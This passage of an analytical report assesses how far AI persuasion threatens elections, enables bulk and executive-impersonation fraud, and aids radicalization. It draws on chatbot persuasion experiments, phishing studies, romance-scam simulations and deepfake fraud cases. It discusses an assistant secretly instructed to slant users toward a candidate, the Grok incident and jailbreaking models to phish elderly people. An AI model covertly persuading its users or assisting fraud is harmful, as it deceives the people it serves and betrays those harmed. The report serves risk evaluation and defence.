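Drawing on many randomized experiments, Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people from opposing groups who receive the same information shift their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The groups still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. The shifts are usually small, around five percentage points after reading an opinion piece or watching an advertisement, and a third to a half of the effect remains ten days later.

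In one of the experiments, people read a newspaper article in which the US senator Rand Paul called for a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article moved Republicans in an online sample by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Coppock and two colleagues repeated the experiment with congressional staff, journalists, lawyers and others who work close to policy. In that group, Republicans moved by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29.

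None of the book's experiments found a group that moved away from the message. This somewhat supports the assumption that no individual moves away from it, and so supports the 10 percent limit over the 70 percent one.

Research on microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to personal data, suggests something similar. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, a message written for one kind of person should persuade that kind of person much better than a general message would. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested video ads on more than 23,000 people and several targeting strategies on another 5,000. MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that choosing the ad by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding more characteristics brought no further gain, and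 the benefit of targeting differed considerably between the two policies tested.

Tests with language models have mostly found less benefit from tailoring messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 was given up to nine facts about each reader. Its tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and its untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Argyle (2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British study, where the model held a conversation and in some versions had extra training on personal data, personalization added only 0.43 points.

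Some studies have found an advantage for personalized messages. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports a small but consistent advantage for ads matched to the reader's personality, though people only rated how persuasive the ads seemed, which is weaker evidence than a change of opinion. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs poorly. They regard their result as a lower bound on what language models could do, and models have improved a great deal since then.

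This is strong evidence about threats that need mass opinion shifts. An attacker who wants to shift an electorate should not expect to find a large group of voters ten times as persuadable as the rest, and tailoring each message would probably add little.

Similar group averages are much weaker evidence about pool threats, because they do not show that large individual shifts are rare. If 5 percent of people in every age group, party and income bracket moved 100 points and the rest did not move, every group would have an average effect of 5 points, the same as if each person had moved 5. Comparing group averages cannot distinguish between these cases, however many groups there are.

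Coppock's claim is explicitly about averages. He says the stronger claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, would be trivially easy to disprove. His own flat-tax experiment nearly disproves it, since the Republicans in the online sample moved twice as far as the Democrats and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. He is right that such differences seldom matter in politics, but they matter more to an attacker looking for the least resistant person in a company.

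In Coppock's *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), in which five political scientists discuss the book, James Druckman notes that it does not explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message, or messages aimed at particular groups. Motivation is what a recruiter looks for. A person's debts may predict their response to an offer of money much better than their age or party does.

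The microtargeting experiments keep the same participants and vary the message, whereas a recruiter can keep the same message and vary whom to approach. Even if tailoring messages never worked, a recruiter would still benefit from approaching someone with a grudge. A null result for a whole population can also hide differences within it. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but affected some subgroups differently from others.

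### What a large average shows

A large average effect is much easier to interpret than a small one, because a mean can only be large if a fair number of people moved. When the outcome is a yes-or-no act, the average effect is the minimum share of people who were persuaded to act. In the first of their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Sampling error aside, at least 12.8 percent of participants signed because of the conversation. The true share is higher if the conversation also dissuaded some people from signing.

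A similar minimum holds for opinions. No one can move more than 100 points, so if the mean is m, the fraction of people who moved t points or more must be at least (m − t)/(100 − t). If the average is 15.9 points, at least 6.6 percent of people moved 10 points or more. But possibly no one moved 50 points, so a large average proves only the ability that the experiment measured.

A small average effect on opinion does not show that a persuader is harmless. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinion by an average of 4.7 points, and AI shifted it by 8.2 points more. Even people who had qualified through a persuasion tournament and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000 averaged only 7.2. Yet some ordinary people talk others into fraud, espionage and violence, even though the average effect for the public is small.

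## Election manipulation

Average effects are the right kind of evidence about elections because an election adds up individual votes, much as an average does. Suppose a chatbot wins over 30 of every 1,000 voters it talks to and drives away 10. The losses offset some of the gains in both the vote count and the average, so its candidate gains a net 20 votes and an experiment on vote choice would show an average effect of 2 percentage points.

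The average must be of votes, not points on an opinion scale. It must also include everyone the attacker approached, even people who ignored or disliked the message.

### From an average effect to a margin

A developer can't stop at the average, because a small effect on enough people still changes a result. The calculation is:

votes switched = voters reached × share who engage × share of those who switch × share of the change that lasts until polling day

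Persuading a voter to switch between the two leading candidates changes the margin by two votes. Persuading someone to turn out or stay home changes it by one. Any votes that opponents win back reduce the attacker's total.

To change the result of an election, an attacker has to overcome the winning margin. In November 2026, the Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District by 317 votes (Nir and Singer, *Morning Digest*, 2026). The hand recount covered more than 325,000 ballots (MPR News, *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat*, 2026). Before the recount, the state had certified a lead of 322 votes (CBS News, *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District*, 2026).

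The table compares that race with two presidential contests and with other 2026 races from The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, whose tallies are unofficial.

| Contest | Votes cast | Margin | Margin as a share of votes | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | About 6 million | 537 | 0.01% | 269 |
| Minnesota 1st District, US House, 2026 | More than 325,000 | 317 | 0.1% | 159 |
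| Georgia, president, 2020 | About 5 million | 11,779 | 0.2% | 5,890 |
| Arkansas 2nd District, US House, 2026 | 250,393 | 4,423 | 1.8% | 2,212 |
| Michigan 4th District, US House, 2026 | 367,662 | 6,504 | 1.8% | 3,253 |
| Iowa attorney general, 2026 | 1,340,029 | 23,692 | 1.8% | 11,847 |
| Florida attorney general, 2026 | 8,210,749 | 151,877 | 1.8% | 75,939 |

To change the result, about one voter in 2,000 would have had to switch in the Minnesota race, and roughly one in 110 in the races with a margin of 1.8 percent. Four new members of the New Hampshire House won by a single vote, according to a Boston Globe story cited in Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026).

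Reversing the result in one close seat may not change who controls a legislature. Johnson's win gave the Democrats their 260th seat in a House where 218 make a majority, so an attacker who wanted to deny them control would have had to reverse 43 contests. A presidential election is more vulnerable because one state can decide it, as Florida did in 2000.

### How many votes a conversation changes

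The experiments closest to a real vote took place around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned people to a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted one side, then measured the change in their opinions and voting intentions. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Rand told Scientific American that the conversation moved their ratings by a couple of points, which he called a modest effect but a good deal larger than that of a typical campaign ad.

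The Spokesman-Review reported that about 1 in 10 Canadian and Polish participants went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States. Among Americans, the pro-Harris chatbot won over 1 in 21 and the pro-Trump chatbot 1 in 35, according to Futurism. These figures measure stated voting intentions, not votes. Some of the converts may also have been undecided beforehand, and each of those would add one vote to the candidate's margin, rather than the two added by someone who switched from the opponent.

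Opinions on policy questions are easier to shift than opinions on candidates. Velez and colleagues measured a 21-point shift on their basic income ballot question, about five times the American presidential figure. They chose the subject partly because few politicians talk about it and many voters have no firm view. A referendum on an obscure question is therefore probably an easier target than a presidential race, in which most people know the candidates well.

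Campaigns already pay people to talk to voters, so the value of AI to them depends on how much it adds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a test against 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The canvassers shifted opinions on policy by 6.9 points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. Canvassers and AI then asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by just under 7. Giving away part of an unexpected pound takes little sacrifice, as does voting for a different candidate, so the result may be relevant to elections.

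The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, while elite debaters averaged 54 and took a minute and a half to write them. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost 4.2 points of an effect of about 14 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A campaign that works by text message faces a similar limit. The era of the long political text is over, according to Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells campaign chatbots, in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*

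Much of the effect also fades. When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too low to detect. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 percent of that shift remained three weeks later. An attacker would therefore do best to talk to voters close to the election, when rival campaigns are also busiest.

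### Texting a million voters

Suppose a campaign texts one million voters and a chatbot talks to whoever answers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a 2026 campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. If 21 in 100 of those switch, as in the basic income experiment, the calculation is:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 = 3,570 votes, or 7,140 in the margin.

The reply rate is realistic, perhaps a little high. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI-assisted texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the replies can't have decided the race. A partner at Vector Political,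 another vendor, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both statements can be true if the average recipient got four or more texts.

The assumption that 21 in 100 switch is very generous. The figure comes from a study that paid people to discuss a subject few of them felt strongly about and asked for their views immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues also counted neutral answers as votes against the proposal, so some of the 21 moved only from neutral to support. Some people who reply to a campaign text are already supporters, so they have no vote to switch, and others want the messages to stop. Tadepalli reports that only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied in the 1.7 percent campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more.

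| Assumptions, for one million voters texted | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply, 21 in 100 of them switch, nothing fades | 3,570 | 7,140 |
| The same, but 60% of the change lasts until polling day | 2,142 | 4,284 |
| 1.7% reply, 1 in 25 switch, nothing fades | 680 | 1,360 |
| 1.7% reply, 1 in 25 switch, 60% lasts | 408 | 816 |
| 10% reply, 21 in 100 switch, nothing fades | 21,000 | 42,000 |

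These rows leave out any effect on people who don't reply. If the text annoyed one in 1,000 of them into switching the other way, the campaign would lose 983 votes, more than it gains in either row that uses the American presidential figure. The rows also leave out opponents, and a rival with an equally good chatbot and a similar voter list would cancel most of the gain.

The attacker must also reach voters in the right contest. Only about 325,000 people voted in Minnesota's 1st District, so no one could text a million voters there. Texting all of them would have moved the margin by about 2,320 votes on the first row's assumptions and about 265 on the fourth row's. Johnson's lead of 317 lies between the two, so it's unclear whether such a campaign could have reversed the result. It could not have reversed the Iowa result, because texting every voter there would have moved the margin by about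 9,600 votes even on the first row's generous assumptions, well short of the 23,692 needed.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. At those prices, $1 million would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That difference would matter in a close race, but a campaign could get the same result by raising more money. The cost per voter would also rise as the campaign ran out of people willing to talk.

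### A slanted assistant with a million users

A company that controls a popular assistant can reach voters without getting them to answer a text. If one million voters in a contest use an assistant with hidden instructions to favor one side, and it persuades 1 in 100 of them to switch from the other side, 10,000 votes change and the margin shifts by 20,000.

The figure of 1 in 100 comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. It already includes users who never encountered the topic, so it needs no further adjustment for the share who engage. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 percentage points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so it includes zero. For a million users, that is between 16,000 votes lost and 37,000 gained, or a change in the margin of between −32,000 and +74,000 votes. The evidence for the small shift in attitudes (0.034 standard deviations)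 is somewhat stronger, but its interval also starts at about zero.

The experiment was too small to show that a slanted assistant has no effect on votes, so a developer shouldn't report it as proof of that. Narrowing the interval to half a point either side would have required about 73,000 people to finish the study, and 2,566 did.

In several ways, the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would be in an election. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks of hidden persuasion, only a third of the treated users had come across basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.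 Elections would offer fewer natural openings. About 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, and in a sample of American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting. People are also harder to persuade about candidates than about an unfamiliar policy.

A determined company could do more than the researchers did. They told the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session and gave it no extra training in persuasion. They also studied one issue for eight weeks, whereas a company could slant many answers for years.

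Pushing harder would make the slant easier to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, treated users were more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, though both differences were small. Outsiders can also repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions and look for changes in its answers. People quickly noticed in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, but a subtle bias toward one candidate would be harder to catch.

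These calculations apply to different attackers. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards gets its persuasive skill but not its users, so they have to find an audience by texting, advertising or posting. Only a company with a large audience, or someone who can secretly change the instructions that company gives its model, can use the second route and persuade people who already use the model. An inability argument about what outsiders could do with a model doesn't cover what its owner could do.

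### The missing effect in real elections

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, the 2026 midterms should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost heavily. He reasons that if the ads had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

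This is decent evidence against a huge effect but not against a small one. Polls can miss by four points, so a one-point gain for the side that lost could easily go undetected, and Johnson won by a tenth of a point. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. AI-generated ads also don't hold conversations, so we can learn little from the $187 million about chatbots that do.

The low reply rates are much better evidence for his case, and they fit Simon's explanation that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes the same point about its own results. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time unless someone paid them.

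Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report is from 2024, when models were much weaker, and OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught.

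Schroeder and colleagues accept that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinion or turnout. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts. They think swarms of AI-controlled accounts could do better because the accounts could map communities, join them and constantly adjust their messages. They also warn that swarms could create the false appearance of a majority, which an experiment with a single chatbot doesn't test. These arguments are reasons to run an experiment in which participants join a discussion full of coordinated accounts, but they aren't yet evidence that such accounts change votes. The accounts would also face the same competition for attention as every other campaign.

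Control of a widely used assistant is a stronger reply to Tadepalli, because users come to the assistant themselves. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week. People who ask about politics directly invite a longer answer than the passing mentions that Velez and colleagues tested. They may also be the hardest to persuade, since they tend to follow politics closely. The midterms tested this threat only if some company secretly slanted its assistant, and Tadepalli offers no evidence that any did.

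AI can also harm elections without changing any votes. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, doubts that AI will swing results soon and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. People may come to believe that AI has corrupted an election even if it barely played a part. Schroeder and colleagues add that coordinated efforts to cast doubt on election authorities could make voters more willing to accept a postponed election or a rejected result. The right evidence for this threat would also be an average effect, but on trust in the count rather than on candidate preference.

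### What a developer can claim

The calculation for texting gives a limit that holds for electorates of any size. If an attacker texts every voter, 1.7 percent reply, and 21 percent of those who reply switch sides, the margin moves by 0.7 percentage points. The highest conversion rate in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was 48 percent, among people who had initially opposed a policy. Even if everyone who replied were that easy to convert, the margin would move by only 1.6 points. A developer can therefore claim that, at 2026 reply rates, a chatbot that texts voters won't overturn a contest decided by two points or more. For contests within about half a point, such as Georgia in 2020 or Minnesota's 1st District, the developer can claim only that the attack is unlikely to succeed without favorable assumptions.

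The evidence supports only a weaker claim about a slanted assistant. If half the voters in a contest use it, the best estimate is a one-point change in the margin, but the evidence allows for as much as 3.7 points. If a tenth use it, the best estimate is 0.2 points and the upper limit is 0.7.

Texting has a limited effect mostly because few people reply, not because the model is weak. At the 10 percent reply rate that vendors mention, the same conversations would move the margin by 4.2 points. A developer who relies on this limit should check reply rates before each election, even if the model hasn't changed.

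## Fraud in bulk and fraud against one high-value target

A fraudster can send a fake bill to a million people and profit if a handful pay, or can spend a month preparing to deceive the one employee who can release a large payment. Both frauds work by making victims think the payment is legitimate, so neither requires changing anyone's opinions.

The useful measure of bulk fraud is therefore how often targets take an action such as clicking, replying or paying. Even a rate far too low to show up in an average can cover the fraudster's costs.

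### The break-even rate

Suppose each approach costs c, each success brings in g, and a fraction p of approaches succeed. N approaches then cost cN and bring in pgN, so the fraudster profits if p is greater than the break-even rate, c/g. If an approach costs 5 cents and a success brings in $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.05/5,000, or 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to show that the true rate is lower.

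The costs and gains in this table are invented.

| Scheme | Cost per approach | Gain per success | Break-even rate | Failures in a row needed to rule out a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk message | $0.05 | $5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Long conversation run by AI | $5 | $40,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Long conversation run by a person | $200 | $40,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Prepared attack on one company | $10,000 | $5 million | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

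Fraud is hardest to rule out when each approach to a victim is cheap. If AI cuts the cost of a long conversation from $200 to $5, the fraudster can break even at one-fortieth of the previous success rate, even if the AI is no more persuasive than the person it replaces. The formula leaves out set-up costs, money launderers' share and the risk of prison, all of which raise the break-even rate.

Ruling out profit is also a much stricter test than ruling out severe harm by OpenAI's definition. At $5,000 per victim, even $100 billion in losses, which is below OpenAI's threshold, would require 20 million victims. If fraudsters could make 10 billion approaches a year, one in 500 would have to succeed, and 1,500 failures in a row would be enough to rule out that success rate. A developer who uses OpenAI's definition needs far less evidence, but has to defend the estimate of 10 billion approaches.

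### How often people click

Most fraud experiments stop before anyone hands over money. Researchers send phishing emails, which are made to look like messages from a trustworthy sender, and count how many people click a link in them.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Some received a generic email and others one based on public information about them.

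| Email | People sent it | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a security researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalizing with AI almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the gain, because only people with public information online could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Of the 600 people with public information who were sent generic emails, between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked, depending on the email and how much information there was. Those rates average about 6 percent, so personalization less than doubled the click rate among people with public information.

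The study's click rates may understate those of a real attack. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used only models they could run on their own machines. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from one of the institutes behind the study, argues that stronger models and unprepared targets would probably produce more clicks.

An earlier experiment produced much higher rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who received a generic scam email, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent for emails written by human experts, 54 percent for emails written by AI and 56 percent for emails written by AI with human help. The participants came mostly from universities and had signed up to receive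 targeted marketing emails, so a personal message from a stranger would not have surprised them.

With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction, so the identical 54 percent figures don't show that AI had caught up with experts. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates for the same 101 people, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

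For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11 percent) clicked. The study had no comparison email, so the result doesn't show whether AI made any difference. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

A developer could easily misread a small test, as the breakdown by model shows. Eight of the 91 emails written by Meta's models succeeded, and none of the 33 written by OpenAI's GPT did. But with only 33 emails, GPT's true success rate could still be as high as 9 percent, about the same as the rate for Meta's models.

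The click rate also depends on the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes one in which researchers sent several emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3 percent clicked, but 37.3 percent did when the email threatened their course registration. A developer who tests only one message could underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly three.

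None of these experiments measured how many of the people who clicked would go on to pay. If 10 percent of recipients click, the 5-cent scheme breaks even when only one in 10,000 of those who click pays. People who click may still keep their money. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the California study told the researchers about a real scam in which he nearly lost money before his bank declined the transaction.

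### A week of conversation

In romance scams, the fraudster spends weeks or months winning someone's trust before mentioning money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent and the human partners 18 percent.

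This is closer to fraud than an opinion experiment is, because the researchers measured an action and the volunteers didn't know they were talking to an AI. But the percentages represent about ten people and four people, so the gap could be due to chance. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred one to the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

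The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy, and that difference is harder to explain by chance. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that an AI can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but it can't provide a success rate for the break-even formula.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust by text, work that an AI could do. Managers made the final request for money themselves because they considered it too important to delegate. Developers therefore can't assume that a model must be able to run a whole scam to be useful to scammers.

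### The employee who can release the money

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues removed the doubt, and the employee paid out about $25 million.

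Two years later, the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It said that Fideuram had to make urgent transfers to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). The fraudsters also used AI to copy the voice of a well-known business lawyer. The chairman believed the request and had his finance department arrange the payments, as Reuters reported in *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). About €95 million went abroad, and €36 million was still missing in September 2026, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

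In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of taking about $129 million from companies in a similar way. *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the men often targeted accounting departments. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) lists reported losses from about $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company to $11.5 million at a British technology company. None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations.

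For each company this is a named-person threat, but a gang can try many companies. If a well-prepared approach works 2 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, a gang that approaches 200 companies has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### False identity

In all of these cases, the fraudsters relied on a false identity. The employee at Arup only had to believe that the chief financial officer wanted a secret transaction. The fraudsters didn't need good arguments for it, because an employee who believes the request is real would make the payment as part of the job.

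Opinion experiments don't measure this, because the persuader has no authority over the participant. A model could score zero on such a test and still write a good request for payment in an executive's name, and a model that debates brilliantly might fail to sound like a particular boss. Tests for other impersonation threats, including impersonation of public officials, have the same gap.

Some evidence suggests that authority works without argument. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a 2018 study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson, who analyzed nine simulated phishing emails that a British public body had sent to about 62,000 employees. Appeals to authority and urgency were effective, but employees believed they judged emails by other things, such as whether the sender seemed authentic. A developer therefore can't find out how staff would react to a false order by asking them.

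A payment drill would be a better test. With management's consent, a tester would pose as an executive and ask staff who handle payments to send money to a dummy account. The drill would measure the share who send it without first calling the real executive. Some staff would get the request from an AI and others from a human impostor, so the developer could see what AI adds. A company may have very few people who can send payments, so the drill would need many companies.

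Heaton argues that the alleged $129 million scheme worked because companies let a convincing voice authorize a payment, not because the fakes were perfect. If he is right, requiring a call back to a known number would stop many such frauds, however good the AI is. An inability argument can take such rules into account because they are part of the world rather than the model. The developer would have to show that most companies follow them, though, and even Fideuram, a bank, sent the money.

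A fraudster can use a text-only model to write what a cloned voice says and get the voice itself from another program. The model's developer therefore can't rule out voice fraud just because the model can't copy a voice.

### Official losses and AI's share

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints about internet crime and losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. For the first time, it also counts the complaints that involve AI.

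| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The fraud category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier, or take over a real email account, to get a company to send them money.

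The true share of fraud that involves AI is almost certainly higher. The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentioned AI, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the FBI notes that many victims don't realize AI may have played a part. All 34 scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT every day. Yet only 2 percent of romance fraud losses and 7 percent of investment fraud losses carry the AI label.

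The $30 million the FBI recorded for business email compromise in 2025 looks especially low. It rests on 135 complaints, and prosecutors attribute more than four times as much, $129 million, to one group. The comparison is loose because the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and had victims outside the United States.

None of this measures how much harm AI added. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to polish a translation might have taken the same amount without it, but the FBI counts the whole loss as AI-related if the victim mentions AI. The 4.3 percent figure probably understates how often AI is involved, and nobody knows whether it understates or overstates the harm AI caused.

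### Would the fraud have happened anyway?

A developer could object that fraud was a huge business before chatbots existed. On this view, what matters is how much harm a model adds, not whether it can help with a scam.

That is a fair standard, and some of the evidence favors the developer. Criminals stole about $3 billion through business email compromise in cases reported without any mention of AI. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that forced labor still cost less than AI models, which was the main barrier to full automation. But Gressel and colleagues expect automation to grow as AI gets cheaper and police raid more scam compounds.

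The added harm also depends on what the fraudster would have done without AI. In the German study, the security researcher spent seven minutes on each personalized email. At $30 an hour, each email costs $3.50, so $1,000 pays for 286 emails, which would get about 69 clicks. The AI's emails cost 3 cents each, so $1,000 pays for about 33,000 emails, which would get about 3,300 clicks. Each AI email was less than half as likely to get a click, but the same money would get 48 times as many clicks. Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are many targets.

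Most bulk fraudsters, however, would have sent everyone the same email rather than writing each one by hand. Suppose a fraudster has a list of 1,000 people with public profiles, a generic email costs a tenth of a cent, and each click is worth $5 on average because one in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 payment. At the like-for-like click rate of about 6 percent, generic emails would earn about $299 after costs. Personalized AI emails would get 100 clicks and earn $470. AI then increases the fraudster's profit by a little over half, which is serious but far less than a 48-fold increase.

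Fraudsters can already download models like the ones in the German study, so a developer could argue that releasing another adds no risk. This is true only if the new model is no better at the task. If it matched the human researcher's 24.2 percent at the same 3 cents, the list of 1,000 people would earn the fraudster about $1,180, two and a half times as much as with the models in the study. A developer who makes this argument should test the new model against the best freely available one, with the same targets and budget, and count how many targets act.

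## Radicalization

Radicalization toward violence is a pool threat, as bulk fraud usually is, and the pool is everyone who might open a chat. But it requires a far larger shift in a person's thinking than fraud does, because a fraud victim thinks the payment is legitimate, while an attacker knows he is going to kill people and will probably die or go to prison.

Recruits also often make the first contact. Someone with a grievance can open a chatbot and keep asking until it agrees with him, so the low reply rates that limit text-message campaigns offer little protection here. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that "terrorist chatbots" could become a new route to radicalization, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. An inability argument has to cover both chatbots built to recruit and ordinary assistants that agree too readily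 with a user who is already partly radicalized.

### Extreme opinions and violent acts

Most people with extreme opinions never do anything violent. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko therefore describe radicalization with two pyramids, which START's *Understanding political radicalization* summarizes. The opinion pyramid ranks people by how extreme their ideas are. The action pyramid runs from doing nothing, through legal activism, to political violence and terrorism. A person can be near the top of one and at the bottom of the other.

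McCauley estimates that 99 percent of people with radical opinions never move to radical action. In ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology*, he cites about 100,000 US Muslims who believe that suicide attacks on civilians are often or sometimes justified in defense of Islam, of whom fewer than 1,000 count as security threats. If a chatbot brought another 1,000 people to that opinion, and they resembled those who already hold it, fewer than ten would become security threats, and presumably fewer still would attack anyone.

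A test of opinions can also miss dangerous people. McCauley notes that many people join militant groups without holding radical ideas, because they want status, comradeship, revenge or an escape from their problems. A chatbot that offered a lonely teenager a place in such a group might recruit him without changing his politics, so testing his opinions would show no effect.

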